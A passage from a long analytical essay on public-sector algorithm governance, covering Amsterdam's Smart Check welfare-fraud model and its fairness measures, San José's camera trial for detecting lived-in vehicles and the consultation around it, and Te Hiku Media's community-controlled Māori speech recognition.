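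The Participation Council was the exception. This committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other outsiders advises the city on behalf of welfare recipients. City employees presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, recalled that the council wanted to know whether the system would help recipients, and that "everyone was against it". Two further meetings did not change the members' minds. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and stopped taking part.

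In response to some of the council's comments, the city had already reduced the number of variables and excluded some that could introduce bias, such as age. But it overruled the council on whether to continue at all, and set aside the argument that the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At that rate, the city would score 1,000 people to find about 30 who had committed fraud. City officials could answer that they were also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common, and that caseworkers read all 1,000 applications anyway. This is a fair answer about efficiency, but it doesn't address the council's view that the city had no right to run such an experiment on people who depend on it for money.

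Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members felt strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may be right, but the council could still have had good reasons to object. It gave its reasons in writing two months before the city ran its first bias test, when stopping would have cost much less.

Elected politicians had even less influence. City council members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" and not asked to decide anything.

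### Four measures of fairness

The city had to define bias before it could test for it. Besides false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), a model produces true positives (TP), which are correct flags, and true negatives (TN), which are applications it correctly leaves unflagged. Lighthouse calculated four measures from these counts for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The figures below describe the city's model before any correction.

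| Measure | What it gives | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of the whole group that the model flags | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | The share of flags that are wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of the people who needed no investigation | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

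The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often mistaken. A company selling this model could have reported only the false discovery rate and called the model fair to migrants.

The city chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that wrongful investigations do harm, so each group should carry an equal part of that burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. An extreme case supports their reasoning. Suppose a model flags 300 of every 1,000 migrants and 30 of every 1,000 other people, and a third of the flags in each group are wrong. The false discovery rates are equal, but 100 of every 1,000 migrants are wrongly investigated, compared with 10 of every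 1,000 other people.

All four measures are comparative, so a city could satisfy any of them by treating everyone equally badly. Someone also has to monitor the total number of wrongful investigations. *Algorithmic Fairness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that some philosophers understand algorithmic fairness in general as comparative.

### Why the measures conflict

The percentages in the table are enough to work out how many people in each group had the label "investigation-worthy". Call this share p. The people who needed no investigation make up 1 − p of the group, and the model wrongly flagged some of them, so

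false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate.

For Dutch applicants, 1 − p = 13.70 / 25.86 = 0.53, which makes p about 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, 1 − p = 17.68 / 43.88 = 0.40, so p is about 60%. In an imagined 1,000 applicants from each group, the model would have produced these results:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged (TP) | 209 | 353 |
| Wrongly flagged (FP) | 137 | 177 |
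| Missed (FN) | 261 | 244 |
| Correctly left alone (TN) | 393 | 226 |

The formula also shows a problem with the city's measure, the false positive share. Suppose the city had lowered this share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level of 13.7%. Each group would then have 137 wrongful flags per thousand applicants, but the non-Dutch group would have only 403 blameless applicants per thousand, compared with 530 in the Dutch group. A blameless non-Dutch applicant would therefore have a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant. As long as p differs between the groups and the model makes some wrong flags, equal false positive shares mean unequal false positive rates. Equal shares put the same burden on each group, but an honest applicant is more likely to care about her own chance of being wrongly flagged.

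A more general result is known as the impossibility theorem. It involves the false discovery rate (FDR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of the applications needing investigation that the model flags, or TP / (TP + FN). The definitions of these three imply that

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR.

If a model has the same FDR and TPR for two groups, everything on the right side of the equation is equal except p / (1 − p). So if p, the share of true cases, differs between the groups, the FPR must differ too, provided the model flags at least one person correctly and one wrongly in each group. In the Amsterdam data, p / (1 − p) is 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants. A model with equal FDR and TPR for both groups would therefore have flagged blameless non-Dutch applicants 1.67 times as often as blameless Dutch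 ones.

Lighthouse goes further than the theorem, writing that if the true rates differ, reducing bias on the false positive rate "will invariably result in greater bias" on the false discovery rate, statistical parity, or both. The theorem rules out equality on several measures at once, but all the gaps can still narrow together. Suppose better information had let the city halve both kinds of mistake in both groups. The gap between the groups would fall from 18 percentage points to 16 in the share flagged, from 6 to 1 in the false discovery rate, from 4 to 2 in the false positive share, and from 18 to 9 in the false positive rate. Lighthouse's description fits what happened in Amsterdam, where the city adjusted the model without better information and the gap in the false discovery rate grew. Improving the data could still help other teams narrow the gaps.

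The calculation also assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose caseworkers had been too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, and 50 of the 353 "correct" flags in the table were really wrong. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would then be 227 / 530, or 43%, and they would do worse on the one measure where they had done better. Labelling errors could also explain part of the difference between 47% and 60%. No fairness measure can reveal these errors, because every measure that counts mistakes uses the labels to identify them.

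### Correcting the model

In May 2022 the city ran its first bias test, using recent applications that were not in the model's training data. Experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

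The team also tested the city's caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The staff knew that the project would end if they couldn't fix the model, so they tried reweighting. This technique changes how much each past case counts in training. Imagine 100 past investigations, half of people with a Western nationality and half of people with a non-Western one. Investigators labelled 20 of the Western cases and 30 of the non-Western cases "investigation-worthy". A model trained on these will learn that anything typical of non-Western applicants, such as a certain housing situation, is a sign of trouble. To counteract this, the team can change the weights as follows:

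| Past cases | Number | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Western, not worthy | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |

In the weighted data, half of each group has the label, so nationality no longer predicts it. The finished model still doesn't use nationality, but it is less likely to treat features associated with nationality as suspicious. The numbers here are invented, but Amsterdam changed its weights in these directions.

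After the correction, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning, who joined at this point, took the results as permission to continue.

The city had corrected Smart Check only for nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, saw the plan in February 2023 and wrote to officials that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the national statistics office CBS, describes an earlier study that the city could also have learned from. In 2020, a researcher named Goedhart compared several fairness corrections at the City of Amsterdam and concluded that they "don't always deliver on their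 promises", and that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the original data. Smart Check's original data came from a few thousand selective investigations with subjective labels.

### The pilot

Sources disagree on the pilot's dates. The joint article gives March 2023 as the planned start, and Lighthouse's methodology gives June to August. The city's register entry, written before the results came in, gives April to July. A description the city published afterwards on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives April to August. The pilot most likely started in April, the month both city documents give, and probably ended in August, as the later one has it.

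The model scored nearly 1,600 applications in those months, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but mostly increased it, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

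The model flagged too many applicants because it had learned from data in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse thinks that a higher threshold would have solved this. It found the reversed bias harder to explain. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those on whom the city had tested the corrected model, or the new weights may have overcorrected.

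Chance may also have contributed. The published percentages have no margins of error, and 1,600 applications is a small sample once divided by group. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher. An unbiased model would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that the city had failed to show the model was fair than that the model was biased against women. The same caution applies to the earlier, encouraging results.

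It is also unclear what the city compared the model with. According to the joint article, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse's methodology, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the methodology is right, the finding that Smart Check was no better than people is based on how caseworkers had handled other applications at other times.

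### The parents nobody tested

Lighthouse found that full-time parents had a higher false positive rate than other applicants even before the correction, and that the reweighting made the difference larger. A city spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

This gap is surprising because the childcare scandal was about parents, Lighthouse reported in the spring of 2023 that Rotterdam's model was biased against parents, and Amsterdam's own discontinued scorecard had counted parenthood as a risk. A reviewer could have put parents on the list without any statistics, just by knowing which people Dutch authorities had harmed before. The Participation Council would have been a good source of that knowledge, but it had left the process before the first bias test.

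The omission also shows a limit of reweighting. When the team used it to weaken the link between nationality and suspicion, the model had to rely more on other patterns, and nobody checked how those affected families. After correcting for one group, a team has to test all the others again.

Lighthouse's analysis has weaknesses too. It depended on totals the city calculated, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce its earlier split of the data into training and test sets. Some figures for the corrected model differ from those in the city's bias report, although the conclusions are the same. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

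### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted to keep testing for perhaps another 12 months, and admitted that they could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, but the organisation's own methodology and the joint article give November 2023. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot with such biased results, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

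The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to have personal contact with residents.

People have since drawn three different lessons from the case. Some see it as a success for careful testing, because the city set out to learn whether the model worked, found that it didn't, and ended the pilot after a few months. In Rotterdam, by comparison, a model with far cruder inputs selected people for investigation for about four years. This reading is true but incomplete, because the credit belongs to the pilot and to a politician willing to act on it. The earlier assessments and expert reviews had all led to approval. They improved the design, and the benchmark against human caseworkers was useful, but anyone who had read only the paperwork in early 2023 would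 have expected the model to do well.

De Zwart draws the opposite lesson. He thinks the city used every tool that responsible AI experts recommend and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", because none of the tools led anyone with authority to ask whether it is legitimate to judge people by statistics about others. IJmker likewise worried that the protocols had obscured political questions, such as what the city thinks of profiling. In a 2023 briefing, Amnesty International called it almost impossible to develop algorithmic systems without bias. In June 2026 it called for a ban on risk profiling by public authorities and asked them to stop at once, as van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International*. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

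Smart Check's failure doesn't settle this dispute, because a more accurate model might have passed the same tests and still faced the objection in principle. But the process failed to give that objection a proper hearing. The only body that raised it formally could only advise, the officials who wanted the system decided whether to take the advice, and the elected council heard about it a year later. Courts can force a decision on such objections, though few projects reach court. In 2020, for example, the District Court of The Hague found a national fraud-detection system called SyRI unlawful because it violated the right to private life.

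De Zwart also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It would then flag people for help, though even that carries some danger. Since 2022, the national benefits agency has used a model to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and offers them personal guidance. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, most of whom the agency had found through the model. But as Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports, the national audit office warned in 2025 that fraud investigators could read the notes from these guidance conversations. The agency still uses the model and hasn't entered it in the public register.

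The third lesson comes from Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, who points out that stopping was also a decision to return to caseworkers, whom the city's own test had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than human staff. The pilot results weaken this as an argument for keeping Smart Check. The model was biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers wrongly flagged more often, and it sent more people to investigators, so applicants probably lost nothing when the city dropped it.

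The argument is much stronger as a criticism of what the city did next. For once, officials had measured the bias of a human process, but they didn't correct it. Van der Vliet wasn't surprised by the finding, because her council had always said that the existing system discriminated. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare procedures but has postponed it several times. Even a finished report might not achieve much by itself. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. The agency's board had known of the analysis since December, but the minister called for a thorough investigation only in October, when journalists reported it.

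### What the city has published since

In October 2023, between the end of the pilot and the decision to stop, the city's executive replied to a report by its audit office on how Amsterdam manages algorithms. The audit office had found that the city's rules adequately covered 49 of 61 relevant risks. The reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), doesn't mention Smart Check, but several of its promises address problems the project had. The executive promised to specify who must carry out which bias analysis and when. High-risk algorithms would need its approval, so that a politician would have to take responsibility before a system went into use. It also promised to discuss with the city council how to exclude bias as far as possible, and the trade-offs involved.

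The executive rejected a ban on algorithms as undesirable and unnecessary. It argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker, and agreed with the audit office that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in algorithms. Bodaar was less optimistic about using algorithms in welfare. When journalists asked him in March 2025 about using AI to evaluate applicants, he replied, "Niente, zero, nada."

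The promised changes would have given the Participation Council no more power. A member of the executive who read its letter before approving a pilot could still overrule the council, though he would have to do so under his own name.

The city has not corrected the public record either. Its Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the project ended, and marks the system as out of use. The entry still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. It does not mention that the pilot found otherwise.

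## San José's street cameras and people living in vehicles

In December 2023 San José, California, began sending a car with half a dozen cameras through the south of the city. Four companies tested what their software could recognise in the footage. The city was interested in potholes and illegally dumped rubbish, but also in tents and in vehicles that people lived in. During the trial, Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab) worked with the city's privacy office and local organisations to find out what residents thought of it. After a newspaper revealed the trial, the city shifted the project's focus to road safety. The newspaper probably did more to bring about this change than the residents' comments did, although San José looks like a better example of consultation than Amsterdam, which consulted its Participation Council and then overruled it.

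### A detector for lived-in vehicles

As Young and Kneese recount, the city council told staff in July 2023 to test whether object detection could automate enforcement of the 72-hour parking limit. The city gets thousands of calls a year about vehicles that look abandoned, but people live in some of them. According to Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?*, Khaled Tawfik, the chief information officer, wanted to know which vehicles people were living in so that outreach teams could visit them. The mayor, Matt Mahan, said the city needed to know where they all were "so that we can manage them".

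Software can't detect who sleeps in a van, so it has to use proxies. One company's program looked for litter on the road, lines of parked recreational vehicles (RVs), and unexpected objects such as a coffee maker on a dashboard.

The software was poor at recognising lived-in vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the city's results from December 2023 to July 2024. The software found 97% of potholes, and its accuracy was 88% for rubbish, 70% for RVs and 12.5% for lived-in vehicles. The summary doesn't define the last figure. It could mean that only one in eight flagged vehicles was lived in, so outreach workers would visit seven wrong vehicles for every right one. It could also mean that the software found only one in eight lived-in vehicles, so outreach workers would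 miss most of the people they were supposed to help. The software also failed at the council's original task, because it lost track of parked vehicles that had moved slightly.

### What people feared

In 2024, San José had an estimated 6,300 homeless residents, about 70% of whom lived outdoors or in vehicles. People were living in more than 800 RVs. That year the council agreed to develop policies that would ban RVs near schools, restrict parking for oversized vehicles and create new tow-away zones. A map of lived-in vehicles would be as useful for towing them as for sending outreach workers to the people inside.

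Todd Langton, who runs a homeless advocacy group, told Governing that people whose vehicles are towed lose their shelter and often their documents and medication. Other residents wanted the city to be stricter. Students at one high school said homeless people had broken into school buildings and left needles on lunch tables.

In the AIMLab sessions, many residents worried that the city would use the detector to penalise people instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or support. They also talked about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, and asked whether the city was doing enough to stop people losing their homes.

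Tami Rule, who moved into an RV after a fire destroyed her apartment, told a reporter that she mostly disliked the idea of strangers gawking at footage of her belongings, such as the potted plants and bins of clothes she kept outside. She wouldn't mind if somebody came to understand what living in a camper is like.

### Whom the researchers asked, and when

The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab) has since published its method. Its *Session 2 Run of Show* is a sample plan for discussing an "object detection pilot", apparently modelled on San José's. Residents learn about AI in general in the first session, discuss the system in the second, and comment on the findings in the third. The second session lasts 90 minutes. City staff explain the technology for five to seven minutes, then residents have ten minutes for first reactions and 15 on each of three topics: their hopes, their concerns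 and what they expect the city to do with the data.

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), written with a coalition of public agencies, recommends starting an assessment while an organisation is still defining its problem. San José's assessment came later. It was under way in 2024 when *The Guardian* first reported the story, and the sample plan has the facilitator tell residents that the technology "is being tested and evaluated right now". By then the city had chosen a technology, a district and a list of things to look for, but it had not decided whether to use the system more widely, so residents could still affect that decision.

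The lab mostly heard from people who worked for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations that represent homeless people. These organisations know what happens when the city tows someone's home, but an advocate preparing for a meeting about towing might not think of Rule's potted plants. Including people like her takes money and effort. The toolkit's list for each organisation includes two 90-minute sessions, interpreters, gift cards for participants, a fee for the organisation, food and childcare.

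The assessment could not address much of what residents raised. Neither the lab nor the privacy office could lower rents or rewrite the parking policy. They also had no say over other surveillance, such as the parking cameras on city vehicles, which report the number plates of vehicles that break parking rules and are covered by separate City of San José rules.

### Why the city changed course

Young and Kneese write that the city dropped its goals concerning "vehicle blight", lived-in vehicles and encampments and concentrated on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. They give *The Guardian* most of the credit for getting the city to act. The newspaper raised many of the same concerns as the residents on its front page, and an advocacy group called the trial dystopian.

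The city had other reasons to change. The U.S. Department of Transportation says it removed encampments from the trial because of privacy concerns and limited capacity. The city also lost little by dropping a detector with 12.5% accuracy. New funding favored the change too. On 2 August 2024, just after the first phase ended, the city won $260,000 to detect hazards to cyclists and pedestrians, as Automotive Technology's *City of San José Secures $260,000 Grant from Toyota Mobility Foundation* (2024) reports. The assessment seems to have done more to help the city choose a new direction than to make it give up the old one.

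### What became of the detector

The public record on lived-in vehicles is confusing. In September 2025, more than a year after the newspaper story, the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025) still listed them among the things the cameras could detect. Dorsey's local television report, *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions* (2025), also listed them. Both were most likely describing the first phase, since the city's plans for the second were about bike lanes and sidewalks. Later accounts of the second phase mention neither tents nor lived-in vehicles. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* describes second-phase results for potholes, dumping and debris. The system flagged nearly 70% of these before residents reported them.

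The city could bring the detector back. The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment*, which contains the trial's rules, doesn't list detecting tents or lived-in vehicles as a permitted or prohibited use. The rules do permit the city to look for parking violations and abandoned vehicles, and an RV that someone lives in can break a parking rule. They prohibit monitoring "people engaging in legal activity", which might protect someone in a legally parked van, but every new tow-away zone leaves fewer places to park legally. The police may also request stored footage, although the city must blur faces and number plates or delete the data within a month. Tawfik said his department shared nothing with the police during the trial.

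The rubbish detector could still affect people in tents and RVs. The federal summary mentions concerns that it might mistake encampments for rubbish. The second phase also reported mattresses, and a mattress beside an RV could be somebody's bed. In the first phase, staff entered the results into the city's reporting system by hand, but the second was meant to do this automatically. Arias, who works for a partner in the project, describes a planned process in which no person needs to verify what the AI detects. She also reports that surveyed residents were comfortable with the technology only if people oversaw it. Crews can see on arrival whether a reported pothole is real, but they may collect reported rubbish without asking whose it is, so a person should check the rubbish reports first.

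The survey was part of a new round of consultation in 2025, which began with two webinars aimed at groups such as bicycle clubs. The project then put more emphasis on bike lanes. That was a reasonable response to the people who took part, but the result can depend heavily on who is consulted, and a webinar for people who sleep in their vehicles might have produced a different list.

Changing what the cameras looked for did not stop the city from going ahead with the policies that residents had feared the detector would serve. In November 2024 the television station KRON4 reported, in *San Jose launches pilot program to address oversized and lived-in vehicles*, that city staff had identified more than 900 oversized or lived-in vehicles in two months as part of a programme to enforce parking rules. The following August the city began to clear Columbus Park, where about 370 people were staying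 and 120 vehicles served as homes. More than 100 people moved indoors in the first two weeks, according to the *Cleaning Columbus Weekly Report* (2025) from the Office of Mayor Matt Mahan.

### Informed, consulted, or able to refuse

Officials often describe any contact with the public as "engagement", which hides large differences in power. People who learn about a project but are not asked for their opinion have only been informed. San José posted its rules online, notified residents along the car's route, and planned a sticker for the car. Under the rules, the sticker would identify the car as a city vehicle, but passers-by would want to know more about a car carrying cameras.

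The AIMLab sessions and the city's online comment form were both consultations, in which officials ask for people's views before deciding but remain free to ignore them. A veto lets its holders stop a project. Santa Clara County, which includes San José, gives its elected board a veto over county officials' surveillance technology, and Māori organisations that control recordings of their language can withhold the recordings from developers.

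Residents could not veto the street cameras, but some city employees could reject technology. A City of San José list of privacy reviews includes two proposals that failed, one for light poles with cameras, which handled video insecurely, and one for bands that would track schoolchildren.

If residents had a veto, someone would have to decide which residents should hold it. People who live in vehicles could have used it to stop the detector, while the students who wanted RVs away from their school might have used it to stop a safe parking lot. An elected council usually settles such conflicts, but here the council had asked for the trial. People without a fixed address also probably have little influence at elections, which is a good reason to give their objections more weight than they get through a comment form.

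### Does consultation just lend approval?

Critics of consultation argue that it makes a decision look legitimate after officials have taken it. The city can say that it listened, and residents who discuss the details may seem to have accepted the project. AIMLab's sample plan is open to this criticism because its questions cover how the city should use the data, who should have access and how long to keep it, but never directly whether to collect it. City staff told Young and Kneese that such assessments can help prevent a public backlash. An official with that aim might be satisfied once people had calmed down, even if the project had not changed.

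The lab's researchers share some of these worries. In Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024), they ask whether they risk "inadvertently rubber stamping harmful systems" and acknowledge that they often don't have the final say. Developers can also make a discussion pointless by accident. In one of the lab's projects, for example, the product changed dramatically twenty minutes before the first workshop.

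The usual reply is that affected people notice harms that experts miss. Data & Society's *Start Here*, an earlier guide to the method, gives the example of wheelchair users, who are the first to notice a pavement without dropped kerbs. The lab has also tried its method on a service for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa and on a wellness company's chatbot. According to Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, participants needed no expertise in AI to raise dangers that technical audits alone would have missed, including renewed trauma for survivors and dependence on the chatbot.

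The San José case supports part of this reply. An engineer who saw an accuracy of 12.5% would probably have recommended more training images. But a detector that was always right could have been worse for residents who feared towing. Error rates would not reveal this, because the harm depends on what the city does with a correct detection.

But San José's staff could have discovered the danger without the sessions. Reporters and advocates saw it as soon as they heard of the trial. At an earlier public forum in San Diego about cameras in streetlights, Lilly Irani recalls, homeless rights groups predicted that the city would use the cameras to find and clear encampments. San José's staff could have learned a lot by calling San Diego. Consultation adds most when people know something that nobody has written down, and the published accounts of San José contain no clear example of this.

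It can also help by strengthening employees who already have doubts. Some of AIMLab's partners said that having outsiders present let them slow a project down or say no. This is believable, since a junior official can report residents' objections more easily than her own, but it depends on having an official who already has doubts.

Young and Kneese want future assessors to report directly to senior leaders, hold some sessions in public and work with journalists. City staff agreed that an earlier, public assessment could have answered some of the newspaper's concerns. But assessors need a developer's cooperation to see an unfinished system, and may lose it if they brief reporters. A duty to answer every serious objection in writing, like the one US agencies long had for comments on environmental impact statements, would make assessors less dependent on publicity, but it wouldn't let them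 block a system. People sometimes go to court for that kind of power. For example, two nonprofits are suing to stop San José police from searching the city's number-plate records without a warrant, according to the digital rights group EFF, which represents them with the ACLU of Northern California.

### Whether to build it at all

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many US state leaders accept claims about AI's public benefits and start planning how to use it before deciding whether they should. It proposes that states adopt a consistent process that begins with that decision.

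The Center for Civil Rights and Technology's *The Innovation Framework* gives companies similar advice. The center belongs to the Leadership Conference, a coalition of American civil rights groups. The first of the framework's ten "pillars" is to identify appropriate uses, since AI is not the best solution to every problem and some problems need no technology. Under the framework, developers should state what a system is for and refuse to license it for anything else. Its examples of systems that nobody should build include one optimised for surveillance of Black and Brown communities.

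San José's detector shows why such rules can be hard to apply. The city said it wanted to help people, so its officials would not have recognised their project in that example. The framework also has a broader rule against deploying AI that harms historically marginalised communities, but whether the detector broke it depended on who would receive the map, which the company that wrote the software couldn't know. The company could have insisted on a contract that allowed outreach and prohibited towing, though a small firm competing for a city's business has little reason to raise the issue.

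The case for using AI also depends on whether the city lacks information about where people are living in vehicles. In the KTVU television report *City of San Jose testing use of AI to identify potholes, graffiti*, the homeless advocate Scott Wagers asked, "a tool for what?" and said that people needed housing. If shelters are full, finding more vehicles only makes the waiting list longer. The city could reply that it was building hundreds of tiny homes and opening safe parking lots, and that outreach workers can't offer a place to someone they haven't found. But city staff identified 900 vehicles in two months, which weakens this argument for AI.

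The case for using the cameras to find potholes is better. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes*, Ala'a Kolkaila, who works with the mayor's office, points out that residents' reports show where people complain and can miss problems elsewhere. Cameras could help neighbourhoods where few people report problems. She recommends identifying the problem before choosing a technology, and is helping to plan a citywide consultation on what the cameras should detect. The consultation would involve residents earlier than the first trial did, although the city has already chosen the cameras.

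The city needed a trial to find out whether the technology was worth using for potholes, and the trial gave a useful answer. For lived-in vehicles, the trial measured how well software could recognise somebody's home, but residents wanted to know what the city would do after finding one. The council could have decided that in July 2023, before anyone attached a camera to a car.

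## Māori speech technology built under Māori control

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, owned by five Māori tribes, or iwi. It has broadcast in te reo Māori, the Māori language, since 1990. In 2018 it won funding to build speech recognition software, mainly so that people could search and read transcripts of its recordings of elders. Because Te Hiku held the recordings, it could decide whether anyone trained a model on them and on what terms, whereas San José's residents could comment on the street cameras but not refuse them.

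### Why a radio station needed speech recognition

From the late 19th century, New Zealand's authorities tried to replace Māori with English. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues report in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that about 71,000 people, 1.5% of the population, now speak Māori fluently. Many learned it as adults. The few remaining elders who grew up with little English at home have a pronunciation and rhythm that learners want to imitate. Te Hiku has interviewed elders like these on air since the 1990s.

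Te Hiku Media's *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) describes a meeting in May 2013 at which elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that started the station's move into digital technology. They gave the station the mission of spreading the Māori language as spoken in the Far North. A website would help because 84% of the members of the five iwi live outside the region.

Te Hiku built its own platform instead of uploading everything to YouTube, which would have been cheap, because the big platforms require users to sign over certain rights to their content. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, about 20 Māori radio stations now use the platform, and it holds about 1,000 hours of speech from native speakers, some of them born in the late 19th century.

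Transcribing these recordings by hand was slow, and few people knew the language well enough to do it. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) explains that software could help only after learning from transcribed speech, which Te Hiku lacked. The station therefore started with written phrases. A beginner who can't transcribe an elder can still read a phrase aloud, and the phrase then serves as the recording's transcript.

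### Ten days of recording

Te Hiku invited Māori community groups, including canoe-racing teams and dance troupes, to compete for a $5,000 prize by recording the most phrases. More than 2,500 people signed up. In ten days they recorded over 200,000 phrases, which came to about 310 hours of labelled speech. *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022) describes one educator, Te Mihinga Komen, who recorded 4,000 phrases. She recalled Te Hiku's promise as "We look after it, but you still own your audio."

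Engineers usually grade speech recognition by its word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. On Te Hiku's own test, the rate fell from 27% for the first version to 10% by 2024, while the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. An abstract for a talk at the University of Cambridge gives 14% for an early model, probably measured on an easier test. The figures in *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) are 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

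Te Hiku now offers a transcription service called Kaituhi, a pronunciation app called Rongo, and a synthetic voice. Other developers can connect their programs to Te Hiku's speech recognition through Papa Reo, a platform that also covers New Zealand English. Waatea News' *Te reo Māori boosted by AI* (August 2025) reported a million-dollar grant for a pronunciation coach that Te Hiku is building with the University of Auckland.

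A program that marks pronunciation needs to agree with human experts, because a learner who trusts a mistaken mark could practise the wrong pronunciation. *Towards Automatic Marking of Pepeha* (Watson, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested this agreement by comparing a speech recognition platform's scores with the marks trained markers gave 304 people for a short formulaic speech.

### A model that the language specialists held back

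In the Far North, native speakers commonly pronounce *wh* as *h*. They say "hakarongo" for *whakarongo*, "to listen", but still spell it with *wh*. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version of Te Hiku's model, built to stop text going missing when the speaker changed. The new version lost less text than the old one and had a lower error rate. But language specialists reading the transcripts found that it sometimes wrote *whakamua*, "forward", as "haka mua", which makes no sense.

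An invented example shows how the error rate could hide this. Suppose the old model makes 100 errors in 1,000 words. The new model recovers 40 missing words but splits ten words like *whakamua*, and each split counts as two errors, one wrong word and one added word. The total drops to 80 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8% even though the new model splits words in the dialect it was built for.

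At Te Hiku, two or three language specialists review each new model alongside the engineers, and a model they consider unready needs more work before release. They held this model back, although they were prepared to accept another new fault, confusing *ko* and *kua*, because either word could be grammatical in the sentences affected. The team suspected that the 930 hours of English it had added to the training data had caused the model to write every *h* sound as "h". It added about 90 hours from the public campaign, with pronunciations from around the country, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that mixed Māori and English. This fixed the *h* fault, and the error rate fell further.

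The account comes from Te Hiku's own staff, but it is specific about what changed and why. It is a better example of a check changing a system than most of the completed forms in the earlier cases, largely because the people who noticed the problem could stop the release.

### Who may decide about an elder's voice

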